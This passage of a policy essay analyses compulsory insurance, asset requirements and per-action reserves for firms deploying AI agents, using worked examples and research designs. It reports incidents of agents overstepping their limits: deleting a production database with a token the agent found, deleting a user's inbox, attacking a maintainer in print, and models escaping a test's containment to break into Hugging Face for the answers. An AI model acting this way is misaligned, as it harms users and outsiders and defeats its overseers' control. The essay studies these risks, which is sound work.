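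In the worked example, the firm would take no care. It would have at most about $180,000 left after paying the premium, so spending $15,000 on care would save it only about $1,100. The insurer would expect this and charge the rate for careless firms, bringing the firm's expected cost to $50,000. Because the agent earns only $45,000, the firm would give up the agent. Society would avoid the $5,000 annual cost of careless deployment but lose the $10,000 that careful deployment would have been worth.

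| Requirement | What the firm does | Firm's expected cost of running the agent | Yearly value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs the agent carelessly | $2,000 | −$5,000 |
| $2.5 million in its own assets | Cannot run the agent | Not applicable | $0 |
| $5 million in assets and insurance, insurer sees care | Runs the agent carefully | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 million in assets and insurance, insurer cannot see care | Gives up the agent | $50,000 | $0 |

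If the agent earned $60,000 instead, the firm would pay the premium and run the agent carelessly. Society would gain $10,000, compared with $25,000 if the firm took care.

Compulsory insurance can even make a careful firm careless. Without insurance, a firm with $2.505 million would spend $15,000 on care to save $15,030. If it had to buy insurance to reach $5 million of combined backing, it would pay a premium of at least $10,000 and have less than $2.495 million left to lose. Care would then save it less than $15,000 and no longer be worth buying. This effect is small and matters only for firms close to the threshold at which care becomes worthwhile.

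Ordinary moral hazard would be a bigger problem if the law required $5 million of cover from every deployer regardless of its assets. A firm with $5 million of its own would otherwise take care to protect that money, but full cover at a fixed premium would remove that incentive. A rule that counts assets towards the required sum avoids this, because firms that can pay for the harm themselves don't have to insure.

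If insurers can't observe how much care parties take, either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement may be better. Shavell gives an example in which an asset requirement is better. The harm is 100. Half the parties have assets of 20 and half have 50. In each group, half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. Care costs 2.49 and reduces the probability of harm from 15% to 10%. With care, the total of the cost of care and the expected harm is 12.49, so only parties that would gain 13 should take part.

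An asset requirement of 50 excludes all the poorer parties. The richer ones take care because doing so reduces their expected liability by 5% of 50, or 2.5. Their total cost is then 7.49, so those that gain 5 stay out and those that gain 13 go ahead, as they should.

No insurance requirement does as well. The poorer parties never take care, because it would save them at most 1. Some of them will go ahead unless the requirement is at least 86.67, the level needed to push their expected cost above 13. But at that level, the richer parties also have to buy insurance. Even if they are charged the rate for careful parties, the premium leaves them with less than 46.34 to lose, so care saves them less than 2.32 and they stop taking care. Any requirement low enough to keep the richer parties careful lets some careless poorer parties go ahead.

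The example is finely balanced, since care saves the richer parties 2.5 and costs them 2.49. It proves that an asset requirement can be better than insurance, but not that it often is. Insurance does better when care has little effect on the risk, because little is lost if insured people take less care, and the premium still makes them consider the full harm before they take part.

Shavell also mentions the opposite policy of forbidding liability insurance. Owners who fear ruin might be more careful if they couldn't buy it, and the law already bars insurance against criminal fines. But victims could then claim only against the firm's own assets.

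### Proposals for developers

Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance rely on insurers being able to base premiums on how careful the customer is, or to require care as a condition of cover. They differ on who should have to buy the insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* has the most detailed design, which applies to the few developers that build the most advanced models. Its author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but has an interest in demand for AI insurance.

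Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard only if firms were already taking the wrong amount of care, for example because they are judgment-proof, are racing their rivals or have overconfident founders. The insurer must then prevent enough losses to make up for the carelessness that its cover encourages. It can inspect clients, set conditions, adjust premiums or pay for safety research. Trout sees the most potential in insurance against rare disasters that harm outsiders, who, unlike customers, can't respond to an unsafe product by taking their business elsewhere.

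An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single client would fund. In a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, Trout explains this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, but the owner has little reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Trout expects safety research to work the same way, since one developer's findings can help all the others.

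Trout argues against a broad, shallow mandate, which would require many developers and deployers to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide variety of harms. Insurers competing for a new market would tend to set prices too low and learn the size of the risks from later claims. They would have too many clients to examine each one closely. The largest AI companies would use pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outside insurer would check on them. Insurers would also exclude catastrophes, the risks Trout most wants them to study.

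Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate that would require a few developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes. The policies would cover failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and system-wide harm from the widespread use of AI agents. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers they own, and insurers would need a strong financial rating. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects the private market to fail if the requirement goes much above $500 million.

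The government would therefore have to encourage the creation of a new insurer. Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers that share one another's losses have good reason to watch one another, and they could lend the mutual their engineers. Any surplus would be returned to them, reducing the cost of their insurance. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Trout takes both ideas from the American nuclear industry. One of its specialist insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

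Having a single insurer would strengthen the motive for safety research, because an insurer in a competitive market might pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a cheaper rival. But Trout points out that if the law relies on negligence, a single insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, since courts tend to judge a firm's care by what is normal in its industry. Strict liability would remove this incentive because it doesn't depend on industry standards.

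Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to price the risk of an individual developer. They could still require specific precautions, such as protection against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for a model in the material it reads. They could also base premiums on a company's size and sector. Trout argues that even crude pricing of this kind would discourage developers from deploying too much too soon. That is plausible, but the worked example shows that a firm that faces the careless rate whatever it does will give up its agent, even if careful deployment would have been worthwhile.

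The worst disasters could cost far more than $2 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme to cover such losses, with fees based on each developer's risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Weil (2026) makes a different argument for requiring developers to insure in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Some scholars want the state to license private organisations that would compete to certify AI developers as safe. Weil objects that developers would be choosing their own auditors. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it loses its own money if it misjudges a developer's risk.

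But an insurer pays only if its client is liable. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticise the report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Without liability, there would be few claims to insure against, and premiums would give companies little reason to improve. In the worked example, care saves a fully backed firm $30,000 a year if victims always win their cases. If they won only 40% of the time, care would save $12,000, so the firm would no longer spend $15,000 on it.

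Liability legislation could therefore matter as much as the insurance requirement. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If such a law passed, developers' insurance would cost more, but the premium would reflect more of the harm their agents do.

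### Proposals for deployers

Some proposals also apply to firms that use agents. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and suggests that it could apply to either developers or deployers. Three of the report's seven authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab. The report describes AI agents as a growth market for insurers and mentions that Aioi Nissay Dowa already sells cover for some risks of AI tools.

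Weil and colleagues compare agents with self-driving cars. Many drivers couldn't pay even modest damages, which is a strong reason to require them to carry insurance. As cars begin to drive themselves, liability will probably shift to manufacturers, which have far more money and can spread the cost of crashes over a whole fleet. This weakens the case for compulsory insurance. The case is stronger for agents than for self-driving cars because the losses of any one developer or provider are much harder to predict and could be catastrophic.

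This comparison also supports requiring small deployers to carry insurance. A firm with $200,000 and a powerful agent is much like a driver who could never pay for a serious crash. A large developer is more like a car manufacturer, at least for losses of a few million dollars. For losses of that size, compulsory insurance would change the behaviour of small deployers more than that of large developers.

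Trout's objections to a broad mandate apply only partly to small deployers. Small deployers are unlikely to own captive insurers, and $5 million of cover is enough for the whole loss in the worked example. The cost of examining each client is a more serious problem. If the insurer spent $12,000 a year checking the example firm's credentials and backups and passed that cost on, the firm would pay more than the $10,000 that careful deployment is worth. Insurers could tell careful small firms from careless ones at a reasonable price only if inspection were much cheaper, perhaps because software did most of it.

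An insurance requirement would also have to apply to whoever is liable for the harm. Weil and colleagues note that one company may train a model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may sell it to the firm that uses it. Courts might hold the developer responsible while agents are new and users know little about them, then place more responsibility on users as they gain experience. If the law required deployers to insure but courts held developers liable, the deployers' policies would pay for very little. Those policies would also need to cover any promise the deployer has made to indemnify the developer.

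Insurance requirements are least useful against people who deliberately use agents to cause harm. Criminals and terrorist groups often have few assets that a court can reach, and Weil and colleagues doubt that the law could make them buy insurance. Enforcement would be especially difficult if they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Requiring developers to carry insurance could provide some money for victims, but only if the law also held developers liable for misuse.

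The problem can arise in ordinary businesses such as AI legal services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that many providers are young companies with limited funds and that their contracts often restrict what customers can claim. The losses from bad advice to thousands of people could easily exceed such a company's assets. People who need an AI system to explain the law to them may also be unable to judge how good its advice is, so they may not be able to weigh the risk for themselves, as Shavell expects customers to do.

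European scholars have proposed compulsory insurance and guarantee funds for autonomous systems, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). These are meant to compensate victims without a long dispute over who was at fault. But the paper warns that insurance can create moral hazard unless liability still depends on factors such as whether someone checked that the agent would stay within its limits. Trout is even more critical of national compensation funds financed by a flat levy. Careful and careless firms pay the same levy, so it gives them no reason to improve.

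*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators require a minimum level of insurance and that insurers base premiums partly on how much agency a system has. Boddy and Joseph measure agency along three dimensions: how rigidly the system keeps to its preferences, how far it works without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would estimate each one with probes, small statistical models that read the AI system's internal activity. Operators could use the same approach to raise or lower each dimension, and an agent with high settings would cost more to insure if it were used in a sensitive field. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested whether the probes work for this purpose.

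Such a measurement could help an insurer compare agents, but it would require access to the model's internal activity. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so the developer would have to supply the measurement. The measurement would also leave out much of what the deployer controls. For PocketOS, a premium based only on the agent's agency would have been the same even if the company had used a token with narrower permissions or kept a backup with a different host. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes a wider view and tries to estimate insurable losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which it works and what its customers stand to lose.

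## The case for charging each action against a reserve

An insurer that sells a year of cover sets the premium before the agent has done anything, so the deployer pays the same whether the agent drafts emails or deletes databases. A stricter rule would price each action just before the agent takes it, and allow the action only if the deployer's reserve could cover that price. This would tie the agent's permissions directly to the deployer's ability to pay.

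Three designs from 2026 apply the idea at different points. The Actuarial Action Interface charges each risky action against a reserve that shrinks as the agent works. The Agentic Risk Standard requires financial backing before an agent handles a client's money. Verifiable agent insurance lets the agent act, then pays users from a deposit if the agent breaks a promise.

### How the Actuarial Action Interface works

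Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a program that sits between an agent and the systems it can change. The agent has no passwords or tokens for those systems, so it can only propose an action, and the program decides whether to carry it out.

The program first sorts the action into one of seven classes, based on the tool's technical specification rather than the agent's account of what it is doing. The class depends on whether the action commits an outside party, moves money or changes stored data, and on whether anyone could undo the change.

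| Class of action | Example | Result if the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Adding data | Insert a new row in a table | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | Runs anyway, at no charge |
| Changing data | Update a customer's record | The program records what would change but changes nothing |
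| Destroying data | Delete a table | The program logs the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | The payment becomes a draft for human approval |
| Outside commitment | Send an email to a customer | The agent pauses and a person takes over |

The contract fixes these substitutes in advance, so the deployer cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the charge. It also fixes the cap on small payments. The cap does not rise with the reserve, so a rich deployer cannot have a large refund treated as a small one.

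Next, the program works out the charge. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines it as the risk of acting minus the risk of taking the substitute:

c = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the substitute).

Here ρ is a risk measure that gives large losses more weight than a simple average does. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. Calculating the charge exactly for every action would take too long, so the program uses a deliberately high estimate. If the estimate is no more than the remaining reserve, the action runs and the program deducts the charge. Otherwise the agent gets the substitute.

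All agents under the same contract draw on one ledger, so two of them cannot spend the same money.

Suppose a deployer sets aside $10,000 for an agent that issues refunds above the cap. The first refund carries a charge of $200 and the second a charge of $4,000. Both go through, leaving $5,800 in the reserve. The third carries a charge of $7,000, which is more than what remains, so the agent drafts it for a person to approve. The reviewer may catch a mistake, but approval adds no money to the reserve.

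The order of the refunds determines which one goes through. If the $7,000 refund had come first, it would have gone through, and the $4,000 one would have become the draft. The deployer also gets nothing back when the refunds turn out to be correct, because Chen records the difference between charges and actual losses for future pricing but does not return it to the reserve. A busy agent can therefore run out of authority without making a mistake, and then has to wait for the contract's next period.

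### How much authority a reserve buys

Chen measures the system with a curve that plots the reserve against the share of risky actions the program allows. Most of the tests give more weight to larger payments and outside commitments than to minor changes. A deployer could use the curve to see how large a reserve it would need for a given amount of autonomy.

The curves come from four test environments. One is a simulator with five customer-service cases, such as a routine return and a refund that looks fraudulent. Two use recorded sessions from τ-bench, a public test in which customer-service agents work for a shop or an airline. The fourth uses 360 runs in which three AI models proposed changes to a database.

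| Environment | Reserve that releases half the authority | Reserve that releases 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Refund simulator | 289 | 867 |
| Shop | 576 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | Not reached (79% at 2,500) |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached (55% at 8,000) |

The database agent needed about 22 times as much in reserve as the refund agent for half its authority. Chen attributes the order of the agents to how hard the worst action in each environment is to reverse. A coupon sent by mistake costs little, undoing a booking involves another company, and a deleted table may be impossible to recover. The amounts depend on loss figures that Chen supplied, so a regulator can't use them to decide what sum to require. But requiring the same sum for every agent would probably be far too high for some and far too low for others.

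The same tests show a serious weakness, which is that the controls prevent little or no loss when the reserve is large. In the refund simulator, the average loss was $302 with no controls. A reserve of 100 reduced it to $13 by releasing only a fifth of the agent's authority. A reserve of 400 released 63% and led to a loss of $52. At 1,000, the program released all of the authority, and the loss was the same as with no controls. In the database test, no run deleted a table while the reserve was 6,250 or less. At 6,500, 53% of runs did, and the average loss reached $947, compared with about $1,075 with no controls.

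The system therefore prevents harm by withholding authority from deployers with small reserves. It does not restrict a reckless agent whose deployer has a large enough reserve. That may be acceptable if the reserve pays the victims, but it makes the payment much more important than the permission check.

Chen also ran a live test on a Postgres database with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but that other work depended on, and in the other, it had to clear out rows marked as stale. Each model tried each task five times at each reserve level. With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the whole loss, $1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows, in all 30 runs.

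With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. Its average loss was $540, compared with $1,350 for the others. Two deployers with the same reserve can impose quite different risks, and Chen concludes that the choice of model should affect the terms. A version of the system that sent refused deletions to a person averaged between 1.8 and 3 requests per run, so a deployer with a small reserve would also need somebody available to answer them.

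Chen calls the live test a pilot, since it had only two tasks and left out the largest models. The shop and airline tests replayed old sessions, so the agents could not react when the program blocked an action. The system does not address stolen credentials, so it would not have stopped the request that PocketOS's agent sent with a token it had found. Chen gives reading data a separate allowance instead of a charge, and leaves how to price privacy to later work.

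### What a charge covers

Deleting the table carried a charge of about 6,359, nearly five times the $1,350 loss that followed. In that test, the reserve would have been more than enough to compensate the victim. But changing how the contract weights large losses can reverse this result.

Chen's main measure of risk is

ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)],

where L is the loss, E is the average over possible outcomes and γ controls how much extra weight large losses receive. Take an action with a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss and a harmless substitute. Its expected loss is $50,000. The charge is about $65,000 if γ is one ten-millionth, $906,000 if γ is one millionth, and $4.5 million if γ is one hundred-thousandth.

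The hypothetical firm with $200,000 could run this action only at the lowest of the three settings. If the loss then occurred, $4.8 million of it would go uncompensated. An action can pass the gate when the reserve covers the charge, even if the reserve could not cover the full loss.

Chen also offers a guarantee that, if the estimates are sound, total losses will stay within total charges with a chosen probability, which was 95% in the tests. This is useful for ordinary mistakes, but the firm in the worked example has only a 1% chance of disaster in a year, so a 95% guarantee for that year would hold even if the charges ignored the disaster. A regulator that cared about rare, large losses would have to demand a much higher probability, and Chen's tests are far too small to show that anyone could meet it.

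### Backing for a client's money

*Quantifying Trust* sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, which separates the fee a client pays for a job from any of the client's money that the agent must handle to do it. The standard avoids pricing every step.

Holding the fee in escrow until an evaluator approves the work is enough for a job such as making slides. But when an agent trades or exchanges currency, the client's money may be gone before anyone can check the work. For those jobs, an underwriter can set the premium the client pays and the collateral posted by the provider, the firm that runs the agent. Before the money moves, the underwriter must promise to cover specified losses.

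*Quantifying Trust* gives the example of a client who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider negotiates its fee up from $0.50 to $2, and the client puts the $2 in escrow. The underwriter asks the client for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral. Once both have paid, the agent receives the $10 and makes the exchange, and the provider submits the bank's receipt as evidence. If all goes well, the provider collects its fee and gets the collateral back. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, the client gets the fee back and can claim for the loss, up to the policy's limit.

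In this example, the provider has $3 at stake, including the fee, while the client could lose $10. The provider therefore has some reason to be careful, but the underwriter bears most of the loss. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the client can sign an override and proceed without cover. This is sensible for a client risking their own $10, but it would be a poor rule for protecting strangers, who would have no say in the override.

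The standard also separates the two kinds of job too sharply. It treats a tax return as a job in which the client can lose only the fee, but *Quantifying Trust* warns that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits, which a refund of the fee would not cover. A coding agent that deletes a database presents the same problem, because its user gave it access to something valuable but no money.

A simulation of 5,000 jobs tested the underwriting. On average, a job had a 15% chance of failing. The underwriter charged a premium of

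p(1 − s)M(1 + λ),

where p is the chance of failure, M is the client's money, s is the share covered by collateral and λ is the underwriter's markup. With no markup, clients bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When the markup doubled the premium, they bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Demands for collateral also reduced the rate of failures by 12% to 23%, because they put a stop to some of the riskier jobs.

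With no markup on premiums, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. *Quantifying Trust* takes this as evidence that the underwriter needs a markup. The loss could easily be bad luck, since a premium equal to the expected payout should break even on average. But an underwriter with no margin can't survive much bad luck. With a markup of 10% or more, the underwriter finished with a profit.

Misjudging risk mattered far more. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk attracted clients for 82% of jobs and lost $67,483. Heavy demand for cover may just mean it is too cheap. The simulation used invented failure rates and customer behaviour, so its figures illustrate these trade-offs but don't predict how a real market would behave.

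The standard also needs somebody to decide whether a job has failed. In *RAILS*, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue that escrow and underwriting only carry out that decision, and they propose a separate system for making it. Although their company, Evolutionairy AI, has a stake in the argument, they are right that escrow and underwriting don't make the decision themselves. For example, a bank receipt can prove that an exchange took place, but not whether a legal agent should have accepted a particular clause.

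### A deposit behind a promise

Verifiable agent insurance, a blockchain escrow scheme from Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, narrows the question to whether an agent broke a specific promise. A provider can promise that its agent will email only certain recipients, delete nothing without permission, or pay only merchants on an approved list. Keeping the records costs less than one cent per session.

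Hua and colleagues tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks, including 709 runs in which the agent had broken a rule or carried out an attacker's instructions. The checks detected a breach in 451 of those 709 (63.6%). The researchers then changed two of the benchmarks to keep more structured records, such as a separate entry for each action the user had approved, and the checks detected a breach in 566 (79.8%).

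Detection rates varied widely around the average. With the original records, detection reached 94% for one model on a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, but only 16% for the same model in customer-service work. Many of the customer-service rules depended on what the user had agreed to, and that agreement appeared only in the conversation, which the checks could not use.

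The checks also raised false alarms in 6.7% of clean runs, or 7.4% with the additional records. In one case, a user gave the agent his wife's email address and asked it to send her hotel details. The check flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list.

### How large the payout must be

A provider that pays only for detected breaches has too little reason to prevent them if the payout merely equals the harm. Let h be the harm from a breach, q the chance of detecting it and P the payout. The provider expects to pay qP for each breach. To make that equal the harm, the payout must be

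P = h/q.

At 63.6% detection, the payout must be about 1.6 times the harm, or $1,572 for a breach that costs the user $1,000. At 79.8% detection, it must be about 1.25 times the harm, or $1,253 for the same breach. These figures assume that every victim files a claim. If only half do, the payouts must double.

Customer-service agents would need much larger payouts. The original records showed breaches in 49 of 274 such runs, so the payout would have to be 5.6 times the harm. Better records showed breaches in 164 of the 274, which would cut the payout to 1.7 times the harm. A provider with better records could therefore offer the same deterrent with a deposit about 70% smaller.

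A larger payout corrects the provider's incentive but compensates victims unevenly. Out of 100 users who each lost $1,000, about 64 would receive $1,572 and 36 would receive nothing. Hua and colleagues have not worked out how the payout should be set. They let the provider choose it, and a provider with few assets would have a strong incentive to choose a low one.

False alarms limit how generous the scheme can be. A user who filed a claim after every clean session would win about 6.7% of the time. To make this unprofitable, the scheme must require users to stake at least 7% of the payout on each claim, or about $113 in the $1,572 case. Honest victims would have to risk that stake too, and more than a third would lose it.

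### When many sessions go wrong

A provider must deposit enough for one payout but can use that deposit to back any number of sessions. Suppose it runs 1,000 sessions, each with an independent 1% chance of a $1,000 breach, so the expected harm is $10,000. If the payout is $1,572 and every victim claims, the provider should expect about 6.4 successful claims, and a deposit for one payout would fall short about 99% of the time.

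A provider with nothing else to lose may never top up the deposit, in which case the deposit does little to encourage care. Halving the chance of a breach would cut users' expected losses by $5,000 but the provider's by only about $60, because the provider would still almost certainly lose the whole deposit. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with the deposit in place of the firm's assets.

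If failures are independent, a deposit large enough for 13 payouts, or about $20,000, would cover all successful claims 99% of the time. But if a faulty update caused a breach in every session, about 636 claims would succeed, and the provider would need $1 million.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* describes a safer rule in its protocol, Recourse. An agent may take a new action only if the bond covers that action's maximum payout plus everything already at risk. In tests, a bond worth ten payouts covered bursts of up to eight failures but fell short in a burst of 16. Verifiable agent insurance does not tie permission to the money still available. Users can check the deposit before they start a session, but the agent can keep working after the money has run out.

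### Whether the reserve is real money

The Agentic Risk Standard and verifiable agent insurance both lock up actual funds, while the reserve in Chen's tests is only a ledger entry. A notional budget can still restrain an agent, much as a card limit restrains an employee, but it provides no money to compensate anyone the agent harms. It also gives a judgment-proof deployer no new reason to be careful about actions that fit within the budget.

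*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) goes further and has the operator pay the charge for each action that runs, along with a premium at the start. This has an advantage over liability because the firm pays before any harm occurs and cannot escape by going bankrupt. If the charges in the worked example equalled the expected harm and fell when the firm took precautions, the firm would take them and keep $10,000 a year. That is the same result as with full cover from an insurer that can observe its precautions, but the firm would not need to find $5 million of backing.

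Charges that price the risk well are too small to build an adequate reserve. The careful firm would pay only $20,000 a year, but a victim of the disaster would need $5 million. Chen deliberately sets the charges high so that the reserve will cover losses. But if the charges exceeded 1.5 times the expected harm, careful operation would cost the firm more than the agent brings in, and the firm would give up a worthwhile activity.

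An insurer could collect modest charges from many deployers and promise to pay the rare large loss. Each charge would be the premium for a single action, and the insurer's capital would be the reserve. *Insuring Every Action* provides records that could help settle claims, but it does not set up a fund or name anyone who must pay a victim. Unless someone promises to pay victims, a deployer could pay every charge in full and leave them no better off.

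### Who sets the charges and who gets paid

Each design also depends on figures that nobody can yet check against experience. For one test contract, Chen chose a refund charge of 1.5 times the amount above $50, so a $500 refund carries a charge of 675. The Agentic Risk Standard leaves prices to the underwriter, and *Quantifying Trust* describes estimating risk as the main obstacle. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* sets the size of losses by scenario because there are no systematic records of insurance claims for agents.

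Insurers may eventually be able to base prices on records of what agents do. Until then, who sets the charges matters a great deal. A deployer that sets its own charges can make them so low that any reserve would permit almost any action. An insurer has a reason to set them higher, because it pays if they are too low. A regulator could also set them, but it would have the same shortage of data and less to lose from a mistake.

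None of the three designs gives outsiders a dependable way to collect compensation. The Agentic Risk Standard pays the client who ordered the job, and verifiable agent insurance pays a registered user of the session. PocketOS might have claimed a fixed sum if Cursor had promised that its agent would not delete data without permission, but the car rental firms that lost their bookings and the customers at their counters could not have. The designs therefore do least for strangers, for whom Shavell's case for compulsory backing is strongest.

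### Actions without a price

Some actions do harm that nobody knows how to express as a sum of money. Chen puts commitments to outsiders in the most restricted class because nobody can budget for reversing someone else's obligation. In the airline test, however, the program did price these commitments, and a large enough reserve overrode the classification. When the reserve rose from 500 to 750, the program began to allow bookings, and its estimate of the resulting losses increased 14-fold.

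*Quantifying Trust* acknowledges that defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm have no agreed price, and leaves them to future research. Hua and colleagues restrict their promises to rules that a program can check. In one case they examined, an agent reportedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Their system could have recorded the publication but not judged whether the article was defamatory.

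Recourse has the clearest answer, which is to exclude data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects, and leave them to strict blocks or human approval whatever the size of the bond. This is more honest than inventing a charge. But the reserve then governs mainly accidents that can be measured and largely repaired, such as deleting data that has a recent backup, and other rules must handle many of the worst things an agent could do.

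## The case for ordinary liability and voluntary insurance

Under ordinary liability, a deployer can run any agent without first proving that it could pay for an accident. Victims can sue afterwards, and the deployer decides whether to insure against their claims. Most businesses that use software already work this way. Shavell, whose model also underlies the case for asset requirements, provides some of the best support for keeping this arrangement.

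### When the victims are customers

In *Minimum Asset Requirements*, Shavell (2002) explains how customers, unlike strangers, can give a firm a reason to be careful even when it has few assets to lose in a lawsuit.

Suppose a firm has assets y and could cause a larger harm, h. If the harm happens, the customer recovers y and bears the remaining h − y. The probability of harm is p(x) when the firm spends x on care, so the customer expects to lose p(x)(h − y). A customer who would pay r to a firm that could cover the whole harm will pay this firm only

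r − p(x)(h − y).

Out of that price, the firm pays k to provide the service, x for care and an expected p(x)y in damages. The discount and the damages always add up to p(x)h, however much or little the firm owns, so its profit is

r − k − x − p(x)h.

The firm bears part of the harm through the courts and the rest through its price, so it takes the same care as a firm that could pay in full.

If the $5 million loss in the worked example fell on the firm's own customers, they would bear $4.8 million of it, because the firm has only $200,000. They would want $48,000 a year off the price if the firm were careless, but only $19,200 off if it took care. Taking care would therefore earn the firm $28,800 in higher prices and save it $1,200 in expected liability. Since care costs $15,000, the firm would take care. It would then keep $10,000 a year, equal to what careful deployment is worth to society.

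This assumes that customers can see how careful the firm is. Shavell also considers customers who can't see this but know what the firm owns. They infer that a firm with $200,000 has no reason of its own to spend $15,000 on care, so they assume it takes none and want the full $48,000 off the price. The firm would then lose $5,000 a year by running the agent, so it stops. A firm whose agent brings in $60,000 keeps running it without that care and still leaves society $10,000 better off. An asset requirement would not make either firm more careful, and would only shut down the second one, whose customers accept the risk at that price.

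Firms may also keep quiet about their assets. Shavell expects them to disclose if they can prove what they own, for example with an accountant's certificate. Customers assume that a silent firm has the average assets of all silent firms, so firms with more than that gain by disclosing. Their disclosure lowers the average among the firms still silent and gives the next richest a reason to disclose, until customers can infer that any firm still silent owns almost nothing.

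Shavell allows one exception, for assets that customers can't see and firms can't prove. In his example, two firms have no assets and two have assets above 100. All four sell a product that costs 5 to make and is worth 20 to each of two customers. The product has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 100 unless the firm spends 10 on care. Only the rich firms have a reason to take care, so they need a price of 15, and the poor firms sell at that price too. Customers can't tell the firms apart, so they expect to lose 25 on average. That brings the full cost of buying to 40, and nobody buys. An asset requirement removes the poor firms, and customers start buying again. But Shavell points out that a state that can check firms' assets could publish them instead, which would make the requirement unnecessary.

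### What customers would have to know

The argument works only if customers know that the firm uses an agent, how much damage the agent could do to them and how much the firm could pay. They must also know how careful the firm is, or be able to infer it from the firm's assets. And they need other sellers to turn to, because Shavell's price reductions come from competition.

PocketOS's customers probably knew very little of this. Crane himself didn't know that his token could delete the production database. Allen cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that even insurers could not always tell whether a client was using AI in its ordinary business. A car rental firm choosing booking software is unlikely to do better.

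Only a few leading model developers compete at the top of the supply chain. According to Allen, large firms that buy from them often accept a share of liability that they would refuse to take on with any other supplier. Even buyers that fully understand the risk may be unable to get a discount for bearing it.

These problems weaken the case for relying on customers, but they don't by themselves justify an asset requirement. Requiring deployers to disclose their agents, assets and insurance would give customers much of the information they lack, while still letting them take risks that were worth it to them. Disclosure would not, however, help people who never chose to deal with the firm.

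### Which harms fall on customers

Recent incidents have harmed both customers and outsiders. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted its own user's inbox. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026) covers the Air Canada and Google cases below. Those two systems only produced text, but their victims can be divided in the same way.

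| Incident | Who was harmed | Could they have refused the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs | The user | Yes |
| Air Canada's chatbot gave false information | A customer | In principle |
| PocketOS's agent deleted three months of bookings | The rental firms, which were PocketOS's customers | In principle |
| The same deletion | Drivers waiting at the rental counters | No |
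| Google's AI Overviews allegedly published false claims about the solar installer Wolf River Electric | An outsider | No |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems | An outsider | No |

The Hugging Face intrusion came to light in July 2026. Allen recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off when the models found a flaw in the software meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no chance to negotiate over the risk. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for community defences, but by September OpenAI had not agreed.

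However that dispute ends, OpenAI can afford a large judgment, so ordinary liability gives it a reason to be careful even towards outsiders. Ordinary liability leaves a gap only when a deployer harms outsiders and can't pay.

A law could close that gap by requiring insurance only for outsiders' claims and leaving customers to make their own bargains. This would be consistent with Shavell's result and cost less than insuring every loss. A regulator could not close the gap by sorting agents into those that endanger customers and those that endanger outsiders, because PocketOS's agent harmed both with a single request.

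### Whether a mandate favours large firms

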